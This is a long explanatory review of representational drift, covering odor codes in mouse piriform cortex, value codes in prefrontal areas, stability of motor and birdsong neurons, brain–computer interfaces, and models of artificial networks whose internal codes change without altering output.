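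Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues combined such a test with long recordings from the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Their paper, *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (preprint 2020, final version 2021), describes a neural code that changed almost completely within a month.

### From the nose to the cortex

Each sensory neuron in a mouse's nose has one of a thousand or more types of odor receptor. Neurons with the same receptor send their axons to the same few clusters of synapses, called glomeruli, in the olfactory bulb. An odor therefore activates a particular combination of glomeruli. The bulb's output neurons, the mitral and tufted cells, carry the signal to the piriform cortex and several other areas.

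Axons from each glomerulus scatter across the piriform cortex with no apparent order, so a piriform neuron seems to receive a nearly random mixture of inputs. Wang, Boboila and colleagues (2020) found in *Transient and Persistent Representations of Odor Value in Prefrontal Cortex* that each odor activated about 16 percent of the piriform neurons they imaged. This wiring does not seem to mark an odor as good or bad, so a mouse has to learn what each pattern of activity predicts.

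Many neuroscientists thought that the rest of the brain identifies an odor from the pattern of activity in the piriform cortex. As Carl Schoonover explained to Cashin-Garbutt (2021) in *Learning and forgetting in primary olfactory cortex*, this would be simplest if the pattern stayed the same for life. If the pattern drifts, some other process has to compensate.

### A month of recordings

Schoonover and his colleagues fixed a thin silicon probe with 32 recording sites in each mouse's brain and waited at least five weeks for the tissue to settle. They then followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days, the mice smelled four or eight odors seven times each. The odors had no special meaning for the mice, which had no task to perform.

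The researchers compared how strongly each neuron responded to each odor on different days, using R², the share of the variation in one set of responses that another set predicts. R² was 0.94 between odd and even trials on the same day, but only 0.08 between recordings 32 days apart. Neurons gained and lost responses to particular odors, and only 2.8 percent responded stably to the whole set of odors. Each odor continued to activate about the same share of neurons, so the area had not become less responsive overall.

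The angle between an odor's population vectors grew by 1.0 to 1.3 degrees a day, depending on the method. The researchers calculated the angle from correlations, so 90 degrees means two patterns are uncorrelated. The fitted curve levels off at 89.4 degrees, with a time constant of 28.3 days. In 32 days, the angle would cover about 68 percent of the distance from its starting value to that limit (1 − exp(−32/28.3)).

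A linear readout trained on the first day did little better than chance on the last. When it used only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, its accuracy fell from 74 to 33 percent, with 25 percent expected by chance. Training on several days together did not help, so the earlier recordings could not be used to predict which neurons would still be informative on day 32. In the parietal cortex, by contrast, a fixed readout chosen using data from all the days had worked well for one to two weeks.

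Apparent drift could arise if the probe lost track of the neurons, but a later part of the study provides evidence against this. The codes for some odors drifted less than half as fast as the codes for others, in the same neurons and the same sessions, whereas mistaken identities would have affected all the odors alike. The neurons' waveforms are weaker evidence. The typical neuron's waveform on day 32 had a correlation of 0.97 with its waveform on day 0, but the most similar other neuron recorded on the same day typically had a correlation of 0.92.

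Schoonover and colleagues also argue that changes in alertness can't explain the drift, because such changes would make responses vary around an average instead of moving steadily away from it. This argument addresses day-to-day fluctuations but not a slow trend, such as mice gradually losing interest in the odors and sniffing less. However, the mice that smelled the same odors every day, and so had the most reason to lose interest, showed the least drift.

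Wang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, describe the piriform code as largely unchanged. They imaged six mice in four sessions over a week while the mice learned which odors predicted water. In the last session, a readout trained before learning identified which of four odors was present with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 97 percent for a readout trained in that session, so the code had changed somewhat. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a week is much shorter than a month and Wang's mice smelled the odors many times in training, which seems to slow drift.

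### Fear of an odor paired with shock

To find out whether an important odor has a more stable code, Schoonover and colleagues gave five mice a single training session. They presented one odor eight times with a foot shock and another eight times without one. The next day, and again 16 days later, they tested the mice in an apparatus with an artificial burrow. On both days the mice retreated into the burrow from the shock odor, but not from the other training odor or from neutral ones.

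The code for the shock odor still drifted by about 1.2 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for the odor presented without shock and 1.0 for neutral odors. These rates give no sign that fear conditioning stabilized the code. With five mice, however, the estimates are imprecise (the 95 percent confidence interval for the shock odor is 0.7 to 1.8 degrees a day), so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

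The researchers did not present the shock odor between the two tests, so further experience with it can't have retrained a readout. A downstream area might still have adjusted, for example if the brain replayed old activity patterns during rest, a possibility that Schoonover and colleagues mention.

This evidence that behavior can survive a complete change of code is weaker than it first appears. The mice were tested after 16 days, whereas the fixed readout came close to chance only after 32. For neutral odors, R² was still 0.31 at 16 days. Deciding whether to retreat is also easier than identifying each of eight odors, as the readout had to do. An unchanged readout may therefore have been accurate enough to guide the mice's behavior.

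The experiment also did not test whether the mice needed the piriform cortex to recognize the odor. Driscoll and colleagues had run such a test on the parietal cortex by silencing it. The olfactory bulb also sends signals directly to areas that link smells with value and action, including the cortical amygdala and the olfactory tubercle. If the fear depended on one of these routes, drift in the piriform cortex would not have disrupted it. Schoonover told Cashin-Garbutt that the bulb may in principle be able to identify odors on its own.

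### Daily exposure slows the drift while it lasts

Repeated experience stabilized odor codes more than fear did. Two groups of five mice smelled the same four odors every day for 16 days. One group then continued daily for another 16 days, while the other smelled the odors only every eighth day. During those second 16 days, both groups also smelled unfamiliar odors every eighth day.

In the mice that continued daily exposure, the codes for the familiar odors drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for the unfamiliar ones. In the mice that stopped, the codes for both kinds of odor drifted by 1.0 degree a day. Sixteen days of daily exposure therefore did not measurably slow drift after the exposure ended.

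Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex learns quickly and keeps overwriting what it has learned. This would explain why the code for an odor changes even when the mouse is not smelling it, since learning about other odors, such as those in the home cage, would alter some of the same synapses. Lasting memories would then depend on a slower-learning area downstream.

This account predicts faster drift in mice that live among many odors, because they have more to learn. Schoonover and his colleague Andrew Fink had not tested this when they spoke to Cashin-Garbutt. The opposite seems to hold in the hippocampus, so no single rule about experience seems to cover both areas. New surroundings slowed hippocampal drift in Elyasaf and colleagues' experiment, and more time on a familiar track sped it up in Khatib and colleagues'.

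### Where the brain keeps an odor's value

An odor has a learned value if it predicts something the animal seeks or avoids. Wang and colleagues looked for the brain area where activity first reflects this value. Thirsty mice learned that two odors predicted water and two did not, and showed this by licking before the water arrived. Nearly all learned this in three or four sessions.

Odor responses in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area that receives many axons from the piriform cortex, changed during training. In 364 neurons from five mice, each odor at first weakly activated about 11 percent of the neurons. After training, each rewarded odor activated 29 percent, and most neurons that responded to one rewarded odor also responded to the other. A readout distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odors with 97 percent accuracy, but distinguished the two rewarded odors from each other with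 only 64 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent.

These neurons therefore carried much more information about what an odor predicted than about which odor it was. When the researchers swapped the rewarded and unrewarded odors, 91 percent of the neurons that had responded to the previously rewarded odors responded less to them, and most of those neurons now responded to the newly rewarded odors. After the mice had drunk as much as they wanted, the neurons' response to the rewarded odors fell by about half.

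In another experiment, researchers stimulated piriform axons in the orbitofrontal cortex of five mice and then gave them water. All five learned to lick, while none of the five control mice did. A direct connection between the two areas can therefore support a learned preference. But if the preference depended only on the synapses between these areas, piriform drift should gradually weaken it, because the neurons whose synapses had been strengthened would stop responding to the odor.

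The orbitofrontal value code soon faded. In three mice imaged for up to nine days, it was strongest on day 3 or 4 and had returned to its original strength by days 6 to 9, although the mice still licked for the right odors. When Wang and colleagues split the task into two stages, a value code appeared in the medial prefrontal cortex during the second stage. After prolonged training, 23 percent of the neurons there responded to rewarded odors and a separate 25 percent to unrewarded ones. This code remained strong for up to four days after the mice's performance had leveled off.

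Silencing the two areas had different effects:

| Stage of learning | Orbitofrontal cortex silenced | Medial prefrontal cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that an odor predicts water | 110 trials, against 70 in controls | 76 trials, against 75 |
| Learning to lick for new rewarded odors | 8 trials, against 12 | 16 trials, against 6 |
| Learning not to lick for unrewarded odors | 27 trials, against 24 | 25 trials, against 5 |

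The orbitofrontal cortex thus helps a mouse learn that odors can predict water, and the medial prefrontal cortex helps it learn which ones do. A preference may therefore outlast the value code that helped form it, which would be a larger change than drift within one area. But the researchers silenced these areas during learning, so the results don't show where the brain keeps the value afterwards. The percentages of responding neurons also don't show whether individual neurons were stable, because different neurons could make up the 23 percent on different days.

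In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023) used imaging to follow individual neurons in the prelimbic area, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, of eight mice. The mice learned that one odor was always followed by a reward, another half the time and a third never. The researchers identified 371 neurons in all three training sessions. A neuron's activity was more similar from one session to the next than expected by chance, and neurons that coded for odors rather than licking tended to keep doing so. In five of the mice, a model fitted to responses to these odors also predicted responses to a second set with the same reward probabilities, so the neurons seem to encode reward more than smell.

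Doing better than chance over three sessions is a low standard for stability. The piriform code would probably meet it too, since R² was still 0.52 after eight days. None of these studies makes the comparison that matters, which is between value neurons and odor neurons over the same month in the same mice. Ottenheimer and colleagues also count as stable the orbitofrontal responses to reward-predicting sounds that Namboodiri and colleagues (2019) studied.

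*The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable* (2024) reports much longer recordings. The researchers imaged orbitofrontal neurons for up to 40 weeks in mice choosing between juices. They compared each neuron's activity across sessions and checked whether it still encoded the same variable, such as the value of one option. They found high stability and modest drift, which they estimated was too slow to randomize the circuit within a mouse's lifetime.

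This is the best evidence here for a durable value code, and it comes from the same area where Wang and colleagues saw a value code fade within days. The tasks may explain the difference, because choosing between juices requires a mouse to compare values on every trial, while licking for a familiar odor may soon become routine. However, the mice in the long experiment kept doing the task, so the experiment does not show how long the code would last without use.

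The brain may also keep an odor's value in several places. Ottenheimer and colleagues recorded 5,332 neurons across 11 regions in five other mice. In every region, some neurons' responses increased or decreased in proportion to the chance of reward, and a readout could estimate value about equally well from these neurons in any region. *Striatal hub of dynamic and stabilized prediction coding in forebrain networks* (Winkelmeier, Filosa and colleagues, 2022) found that the olfactory tubercle reflected predicted reward more fully than the primary olfactory cortices did. With value spread this widely, drift in one area might do little harm to the behavior.

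### Whether the relations between odors survive

Drift would be easier to correct if the geometry of the code stayed the same. A downstream area could use a few familiar odors to estimate how the whole code had rotated, then apply the same correction to every other odor. If the geometry also changes, the area may have to relearn odors one by one.

Schoonover and colleagues tested this in the three mice that had smelled eight odors. For each day, they made a table of the correlations between the population vectors for every pair of odors. They measured the difference between two days' tables with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. Suppose the correlations among three odors are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on one day and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 on another. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the distance is:

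√[2 × (0.4² + 0.3² + 0²)] ≈ 0.71

A distance of zero would mean the geometry was intact, even if every neuron had changed its role. In the mice, the distance grew with the number of days between recordings and approached the level expected from shuffled odor labels. This method does not require matching individual neurons across days, so matching errors can't easily explain the result.

The evidence is limited, with only three comparisons at the longest interval. The researchers also chose odors that were as different from one another as possible. They cite earlier work that found a similar geometry across animals in the piriform codes for closely related molecules, but not for unrelated ones. The geometry of codes for related odors may therefore last longer.

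The olfactory bulb seems to preserve the geometry of its odor responses better. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed recordings of mitral cells from mice that smelled odors repeatedly over seven to nine days in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*. The responses weakened, and the plane containing the population vectors for the odors rotated, which is how the researchers define drift. The vectors largely kept their relative positions.

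The angle between the neural responses to two very similar odor mixtures increased over the week, which could make the mixtures easier to tell apart, while the angle between the responses to two dissimilar odors stayed roughly constant. These mice smelled the odors far more often than the mice in the piriform cortex experiments, and the recordings were much shorter, so some of the difference between the results could come from exposure and time rather than from the brain area.

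*Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* followed mitral cells for months and found that the responses of single cells and of the population were relatively stable. This supports the proposal by Schoonover and colleagues that a slow-learning area could use the bulb's signals as a fixed reference while the piriform code drifts.

### Models of odor drift

Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, simulated the bulb and the piriform cortex to see whether random changes in synapses could produce the drift. In their model, the strength J of each excitatory synapse onto the main piriform neurons changes slowly according to:

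dJ/dt = ω(μ − J) + σJξ(t)

The first term pulls the strength back toward an average, μ, at a rate set by ω. The second adds random noise, ξ(t), scaled by σ and by the current strength, so strong synapses fluctuate more than weak ones, a pattern also seen in spines in the auditory cortex. Each synapse's strength changes over time, but the mix of strong and weak synapses stays the same. An odor therefore keeps activating about the same share of neurons, even as which neurons respond changes.

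A faster process operates only while an odor is present. It follows a common learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which adjusts a synapse according to the order in which the two neurons it connects fire. Each presentation reinforces the odor's current pattern and counteracts some of the random change, so frequent exposure slows drift in the model. Raman and O'Leary similarly distinguish random fluctuations from the learning that compensates for them in their account of the cortex.

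The simulated code turned by an average of 1.3 degrees a day, the same as one of the two estimates from the mice. But the strengths of individual responses stayed considerably more alike than in the real recordings:

| Interval | R² in mice (Schoonover and colleagues) | R² in the model (Morales and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 8 days | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 16 days | 0.31 | 0.56 |
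| 24 days | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 32 days | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Morales and colleagues describe this as quantitative agreement, which seems to overstate the match at longer intervals. One possible reason for the gap is that the model leaves out spine turnover, since its synapses can change in strength but can't appear or disappear.

*Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* presents a rival model in which the drift starts in the olfactory bulb. Adult mice keep adding new neurons there, mostly granule cells, which inhibit the mitral and tufted cells. In the simulation, 10 percent of the granule cells received new random connections each day. The responses of individual mitral and tufted cells changed, but their population activity kept most of its structure. The scattered connections to the piriform cortex then turned these small changes into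 drift of the whole piriform code. In this model, too, repeated exposure slowed the drift through spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

eLife's editors judged the evidence for this explanation of drift incomplete, because real mitral and tufted cells seem more stable than the simulated ones. In the published reviews of *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, a referee also objected that the simulation replaces nearly all the granule cells in 11 days, whereas real ones survive for much of an animal's life. The same referee pointed to recent evidence that connections from the bulb to the piriform cortex are not entirely random.

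Both models can reproduce drift that slows with exposure, so that pattern doesn't favor either one. Blocking the birth of new neurons in the bulb would be a better test. If piriform drift continued at the same rate, the cause would more likely lie in the piriform synapses. Neither result would explain how the mice still recognized the shock odor, because the models do not simulate the areas that turn piriform activity into behavior.

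## Learned movements and birdsong

Motor areas are closer to the muscles than the piriform cortex is, so a change in their firing seems more likely to change what the animal does. But the brain has far more neurons than the body has muscles, and many patterns of firing could in principle produce the same movement. The evidence conflicts more for movements than for places or odors. Researchers have reported both drifting and stable neurons during well-practiced movements, and in birdsong both findings come from the same brain area of the same species.

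### Monkeys reaching for targets

In *Motor Learning with Unstable Neural Representations*, Rokni, Richardson and colleagues (2007) analyzed recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that used a handle to move a cursor to targets on a screen. Many neurons in this area fire most when the hand moves in a particular direction, called the neuron's preferred direction. These preferred directions drifted even while the monkeys did a familiar task, and most shifted by as much as 30 degrees within 15 minutes. When the handle exerted unfamiliar forces that the monkeys had to adapt to, the preferred directions also shifted systematically.

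The researchers proposed that the motor cortex is a redundant network that learns noisily. MIT News' *Brain uses both neural 'teacher' and 'tinkerer' in learning* gives Rokni's analogy of a text with two editors. A tinkerer changes words at random, and a teacher corrects the meaning but not the wording. "John is married" might become "John is single", which the teacher corrects to "John is not single". In the researchers' simulated network, noise in learning kept changing the connections, so the code drifted, but error correction kept the movements accurate. Raman and O'Leary later divided synaptic change into fluctuations and compensation, following much the same logic.

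The drift itself is less certain than the theory suggests. According to Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues (2017), in *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, the monkeys' performance kept improving during the task, so some of the change could have been learning. Measurement noise is a bigger problem. Researchers usually estimate a preferred direction, θ*, by fitting a curve to a neuron's firing during movements in different directions, θ:

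Firing rate = b₀ + b₁ cos(θ − θ*)

Here b₀ is the neuron's average rate and b₁ measures how strongly direction affects it. A neuron's spike count varies from reach to reach, so two estimates of θ* will differ even if the neuron has not changed.

Stevenson, Cherian and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical assessment of the stability of neural movement representations*, measured this effect in 201 neurons from four other monkeys during 30 to 40 minutes of familiar reaching. The apparent shifts in preferred direction had a standard deviation of 39 degrees between consecutive blocks of 40 reaches, and 23 degrees between blocks of 120. Real drift should be larger between longer blocks because more time separates them. Noise should shrink with the square root of the number of reaches, which would reduce 39 degrees to 39 ÷ √3, or 22.5 degrees. After the researchers subtracted the variance due to noise,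 the longer blocks had a remaining standard deviation of 1.8 degrees, with an uncertainty of 2.5 degrees.

Before this correction, the neurons seemed to drift about as fast as those in the 2007 study, so noise could explain most of the earlier result. But Stevenson and colleagues did not reanalyze the 2007 recordings, and sessions of less than an hour can't rule out slow drift over weeks.

### Two studies of the same song

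Birdsong allows a stricter test because it varies so little. A male zebra finch learns a single courtship song over roughly 100,000 repetitions and then sings it for the rest of his life, with timing that varies by less than 2 percent. The song depends on a brain area called HVC. About half of the excitatory neurons that carry signals out of HVC fire during the song. Each fires in one or a few brief bursts at fixed moments, and together their bursts span the whole song.

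In *Unstable neurons underlie a stable learned behavior* (2016), Liberti, Markowitz and colleagues imaged these neurons for five days in four finches with small head-mounted microscopes. By the fifth day, 94 of 234 cells (40 percent) had significantly changed their activity during the song. Most cells that fired still did so at the same moment, but their probability of firing had changed, and some cells stopped firing while others started. The changes were larger overnight than during the day. Over each day, the activity moved partway back toward the previous day's average, so some of the overnight change was temporary.

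Other signals in HVC hardly changed. Electrode recordings showed that six inhibitory neurons kept their firing patterns for weeks or months. Liberti and colleagues suggested that inhibition leaves gaps at fixed moments when excitatory neurons can fire. Individual excitatory neurons could then join or drop out of the activity without altering the song.

A later experiment supports a role for inhibition but shows that the original pattern of inhibition can't be the only thing that preserves the song. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large share of HVC's inhibitory neurons in adult birds. The birds' songs deteriorated for 30 to 90 days but eventually became very similar to the originals again, even though some of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

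In *Stable Sequential Activity Underlying the Maintenance of a Precisely Executed Skilled Behavior*, Katlowitz, Picardo and Long (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about the excitatory neurons. They used two-photon imaging to follow 339 neurons for 2 to 57 days in eight finches, which sang to a female while a device held their heads still. Of the 333 neurons they could analyze fully, 96 percent kept the same number of bursts, and only four fell silent. The timing of a burst typically had a standard deviation of 13 milliseconds across days, or 1.5 percent of the song. Much of that could be error, since the typical uncertainty in a single estimate was 11 milliseconds. The deviations also did not grow with time, as they would have if the code were drifting.

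### Why the songbird results differ

The difference in microscopes is probably the main reason. A head-mounted microscope like the one used in 2016 collects light from neurons at different depths, whereas two-photon imaging records from a thin layer. HVC neurons are only 7 to 10 micrometers wide and often lie in clumps, so a spot that looks like one cell may contain several. A slight movement of the microscope could then change which cells contribute to the spot, making a stable neuron seem to change. Katlowitz and colleagues point out that about two-thirds of the cells in the 2016 study were not visible on all five days, which suggests such movement. However, 41 of the 77 cells that were visible every day had also changed, so disappearing cells can't be the whole explanation.

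Differences in singing seem less important. Finches sing more variably when alone than in front of females, and Singh Alvarado, Goffinet and colleagues (2021), in *Neural dynamics underlying birdsong practice and performance*, describe these as practice and performance. Van der Veldt and colleagues reconcile the two studies by suggesting that neurons drift mainly during practice and overnight, during sleep. But in the 2016 study, about a third or more of the cells changed in all four birds, including one that sang to a female. The birds in the 2018 study also sang most of their songs away from the microscope, so if practice had lastingly altered their neurons, the change should have appeared when they next sang to a female.

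Sleep alone can't explain the difference, because the birds in the 2018 study also slept between sessions. Cell type is also a weak explanation, because both teams imaged a mixture of neurons that project to the next motor area and neurons that project to the basal ganglia. But neither team could tell the two types apart, so the proportions might have differed, which could matter if one type is less stable.

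The two teams also measured somewhat different things. The 2018 analysis focused on the number and timing of bursts, using an average of six or seven songs per neuron per day. It could have missed a neuron that kept bursting at the same moment but in fewer songs, the kind of change the 2016 study emphasized. Both studies could therefore be right that the timing is stable, even though they disagree about how reliably each neuron bursts from song to song. The 2018 study is the stronger evidence that individual neurons keep their places in the sequence, because it identified cells better and followed them for longer.

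### Rats pressing a lever

A finch has a brain circuit devoted to one song, so the circuit's stability might be a special case. Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues looked for the same stability in rats, which use their motor areas for many behaviors (*Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, 2022). Six rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements and kept using it for weeks.

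The rats lived in the training boxes while electrodes recorded their neurons around the clock. Dhawale, Poddar and colleagues (2017) had built the recording system, which they described in *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals*. Its software tracks neurons through continuous recordings, so it does not have to find them again after a gap. In three rats the electrodes were in the motor cortex, which rats need to learn the movement but not to carry it out afterwards. In the other three they were in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper area that rats need to perform the learned movement.

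The researchers recorded about 1,150 neurons, more than half of them for three days or less and a few for about six weeks. They measured how similar each neuron's firing during the movement was on different days. In the 49 neurons recorded for at least two weeks, this similarity remained high, whereas the firing patterns of different neurons were almost uncorrelated.

To estimate the rate of drift, they fitted an exponential curve, like those for spine survival, to the correlation between days. A longer time constant, τ, means slower drift. Among neurons recorded for at least four days, the median τ was 87 days in the striatum and 29 days in the motor cortex. Neurons recorded for longer seemed more stable, and extrapolating this trend gave 103 days in the striatum and 75 days in the motor cortex. After two weeks, the correlation would keep 83 percent of its initial value with τ = 75 days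 and 62 percent with τ = 29 days.

The trend may arise partly because motivation, hormones and other internal states fluctuate over days, so a short recording can capture neurons departing from their usual activity but miss their return. The estimates also rose when the researchers analyzed increasingly long portions of the same recordings, so the trend isn't just due to stable neurons being easier to follow. The motor cortex figures still need caution, because one rat supplied 135 of the 148 neurons recorded there for at least four days.

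Small changes in movement accounted for much of the remaining drift. Video showed that the rats' forelimb movements shifted slightly over weeks, and neural activity tended to change more between days when the movement changed more. The average correlation between the neural and movement changes was 0.30 in the striatum and 0.25 in the motor cortex. Random variation in spikes limits how high these correlations can be. Jensen and colleagues simulated neurons with a fixed relation to movement and found similar values, 0.38 in the striatum and 0.22 in the motor cortex. This suggests that changes in movement could explain most of the drift, but the match is too loose to rule out some additional change, especially in the striatum.

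The correlation doesn't show whether the neural activity or the movement changed first. If neural drift altered the movement, it was not in a null direction. The rats could still earn their water because the task can be done by pressing a lever in many ways.

It is also unclear whether all these neurons help produce the movement. The researchers found similar stability when rats shook themselves like wet dogs, an innate movement generated by circuits elsewhere in the brain. Neurons in the motor cortex and striatum may therefore fire consistently because they receive consistent signals about a movement that other areas control. This concern applies less to the striatum during lever pressing, because the rats need the striatum for that task.

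A precisely repeated skill can thus rely on neurons that are stable for weeks, so drift is not universal in the brain. Van der Veldt and colleagues similarly conclude that drift is often slower in motor areas than in the hippocampus and association cortex. But stability may not be universal in motor areas either. *Emergence of Task-Related Motor Cortical Dysfunction in Mice with Progressive Parkinsonism* (2026) used miniature microscopes to follow motor cortex neurons in healthy mice for six weeks. Only 4 percent of the neurons that became more active during movement, and 10 percent of those that became less active, stayed in the same category at three or more ages. This is weaker evidence than the rat recordings because sorting neurons into categories exaggerates change in those near a boundary, and miniature microscopes can blur neighboring cells together. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals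 balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* (2026) still describes the stability of individual neurons as unresolved.

### Aligning population activity across days

Implanted electrodes often lose neurons and pick up others. *Chronic stability of single-channel neurophysiological correlates of gross and fine reaching movements* cites recordings from people and monkeys in which fewer than 40 percent of single units remained stable for 15 days. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, therefore looked for stability in the population as a whole. They recorded for up to two years from monkeys making the same reaching movements.

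The method has two steps. First, principal component analysis finds a few patterns that capture most of the shared variation in each day's activity. The strength of each pattern changes from moment to moment, and these changes trace a path through a space with only a few dimensions. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the combinations of each day's patterns that make the paths from two days as similar as possible. After this alignment, the monkeys' paths were similar even when the recordings were far apart in time.

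Suppose a reach involves two signals, a and b, which rise and fall over time. On the first day, the electrodes record three neurons whose firing follows a, b and a + b. A year later, they record three neurons whose firing follows 2a, a + b and a + 3b. Half of the first neuron's activity now gives a, and subtracting this from the second neuron's activity gives b. Alignment would find a perfect match whether the original neurons had drifted or had stayed the same while the electrodes picked up three others.

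Jensen and colleagues demonstrated this ambiguity with a simulated network of 250 units that controlled five outputs. They trained two networks separately to produce the same outputs, then created a series of intermediate networks to imitate gradual drift. The firing of individual units changed steadily along the series, but the aligned population activity looked as stable as it did in a network whose units did not drift. In the rats, aligning the activity from different days did not make it more similar. This lack of improvement would be expected if the individual neurons were already stable.

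Like preserved geometry, activity that is stable after alignment doesn't show that a downstream area could read the population without adjusting, because the method uses recordings from both days to calculate the alignment.

### Brain–computer interfaces

Researchers rarely know exactly how a neuron's firing affects the muscles during ordinary movement. A brain–computer interface removes this uncertainty. It turns the activity of selected neurons into the movement of a cursor or device, using a readout that the researchers choose, so they know what each neuron contributes.

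Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, used a fixed set of neurons and a fixed readout to control a cursor. The relation between the neurons' activity and the cursor's movement changed during early learning and then became stable. The cursor did not depend on posture or muscles, so changes in posture or muscle activity could not make a stable relation look unstable, as they might in studies of natural reaching.

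This shows that neurons can keep a stable role when a task depends on them, but it is weaker evidence about whether they normally do. When an interface reads only a few neurons, they have few ways to change their activity without affecting the cursor, so a neuron that drifted could quickly spoil control. Jensen and colleagues also caution that interfaces bypass the brain's own readout, which could affect how stable the neurons are.

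The cause of a change matters less to people who use such devices than whether the readout still works. A readout fitted to particular neurons can fail because the neurons' activity drifts or because the electrodes lose them. Alignment could help in either case by converting each day's recordings into a form that an older readout can use.

### Stable neurons may still need upkeep

Stable firing is puzzling because the motor cortex gains and loses spines when mice learn to balance on a rotarod. Ölveczky, senior author on the rat study, told Medical Xpress (2022) that such stability "likely requires an active process".

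*Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex* (Ohbayashi and Picard, 2026) provides some evidence for this in monkeys. The researchers blocked the production of new proteins in part of the motor cortex, which disrupted sequences of movements that the monkeys performed from memory but did not impair movement itself. The disruption lessened with practice but occurred at every stage of learning. The researchers suggest that the brain repeatedly consolidates the memory of a sequence, even after the animal has learned it.

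In finches, the song circuit's pattern of activity may also help keep it stable. Katlowitz and colleagues note that HVC's excitatory neurons are silent when the bird isn't vocalizing, which could prevent unrelated activity from altering their synapses, and that the strong bursts during each song may reinforce the connections that produce it. A rat's motor areas aren't isolated in this way. Ölveczky's group wants to train rats on several similar movements that use the same neurons, to see whether learning a new one destabilizes the old ones.

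## Artificial networks whose internal codes change

Researchers cannot easily test whether learning a new movement destabilizes a rat's old ones, because they cannot measure every synapse involved. They can read every weight in an artificial neural network (the equivalent of a synapse's strength), save a copy of the network at any point in training, and give each copy the same input.

### Many weight settings for one function

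The simplest network with an internal code has two layers of weights:

y = W₂W₁x

The first table of weights, W₁, turns the input x into the activity of hidden units. This activity, W₁x, is the network's code for the input. The second table, W₂, is the readout that turns the code into the output y.

Suppose there are two hidden units, W₁ is the identity matrix (which copies the input unchanged), the readout W₂ is (1, 2) and the input is (3, 1). The code is then (3, 1) and the output is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. If the hidden units swap places along with their output weights, the code becomes (1, 3), the readout becomes (2, 1), and the output is still 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. But the old readout applied to the new code would give 1×1 + 2×3 = 7.

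More generally, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix G, because G⁻¹ undoes whatever G does to the code. G can be a swap, but it can also rotate the code, stretch it or mix the units together. The readout has to change to match these changes, unlike changes in a null direction, which don't affect the output even when the readout is fixed.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every weight setting that solves a given task equally well in a network of this kind. They also simulated a random walk among these settings. At each step they nudged the weights at random, then returned to a perfect solution by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The network's output stayed the same while its code kept changing, and a linear decoder fitted to the initial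 code soon became inaccurate.

Equivalent solutions can differ greatly in their geometry. In some, the code can take almost any form. For one task with 16 items, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution in which the items' codes formed the shape of an elephant. In the solutions with the smallest weights, the task fixes how similar any two items' codes are, so the code as a whole can only rotate or flip.

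The solutions also differ in how well they withstand noise. Noise in the input does the same damage to any two networks that compute the same function, whatever their codes. Noise in the weights does not. Suppose the hidden activity in the example is ten times larger and the readout weights are ten times smaller. The code is then (30, 10), the readout is (0.1, 0.2), and the output is still 5. Adding 0.1 to the first readout weight raises the output of the original network to 5.3, but it raises the output of the rescaled network to 8. Braun and colleagues proved that, with suitably scaled noise, the expected error is lowest when this sum is smallest:

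‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

Here X contains all the training inputs and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The safest networks therefore have weak hidden activity and small readout weights, and the task fixes the geometry of the code in all of them. A brain with fluctuating synapses would benefit from a solution like this, which may be one reason some drifting codes keep their geometry.

The mathematics covers only networks without thresholds, but more realistic networks can also keep the same outputs while their internal activity changes. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden units' activity for 1,024 of the images, when plotted, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

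### Why the weights keep moving after learning

Equivalent solutions explain how a code can change without affecting behavior, but not why the weights would move from one solution to another. In most models of drift, noise in learning causes this movement.

Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*, simulated a network that learns to give similar codes to similar inputs. Rotating all the codes together preserves their similarities, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions. The researchers added random noise to every change in synaptic strength. After learning, the codes kept rotating together like a rigid object, and the similarities between them were almost the same 50,000 steps later. The speed of rotation, D, was approximately:

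D ≈ ¼ησ² × Σ(1/λᵢ²)

Here η is the learning rate, σ² is the strength of the noise, and λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along each main direction the network represents. Doubling σ² doubles the speed of drift. Drift is also faster if the inputs vary little along one of these directions, because they then constrain the code less.

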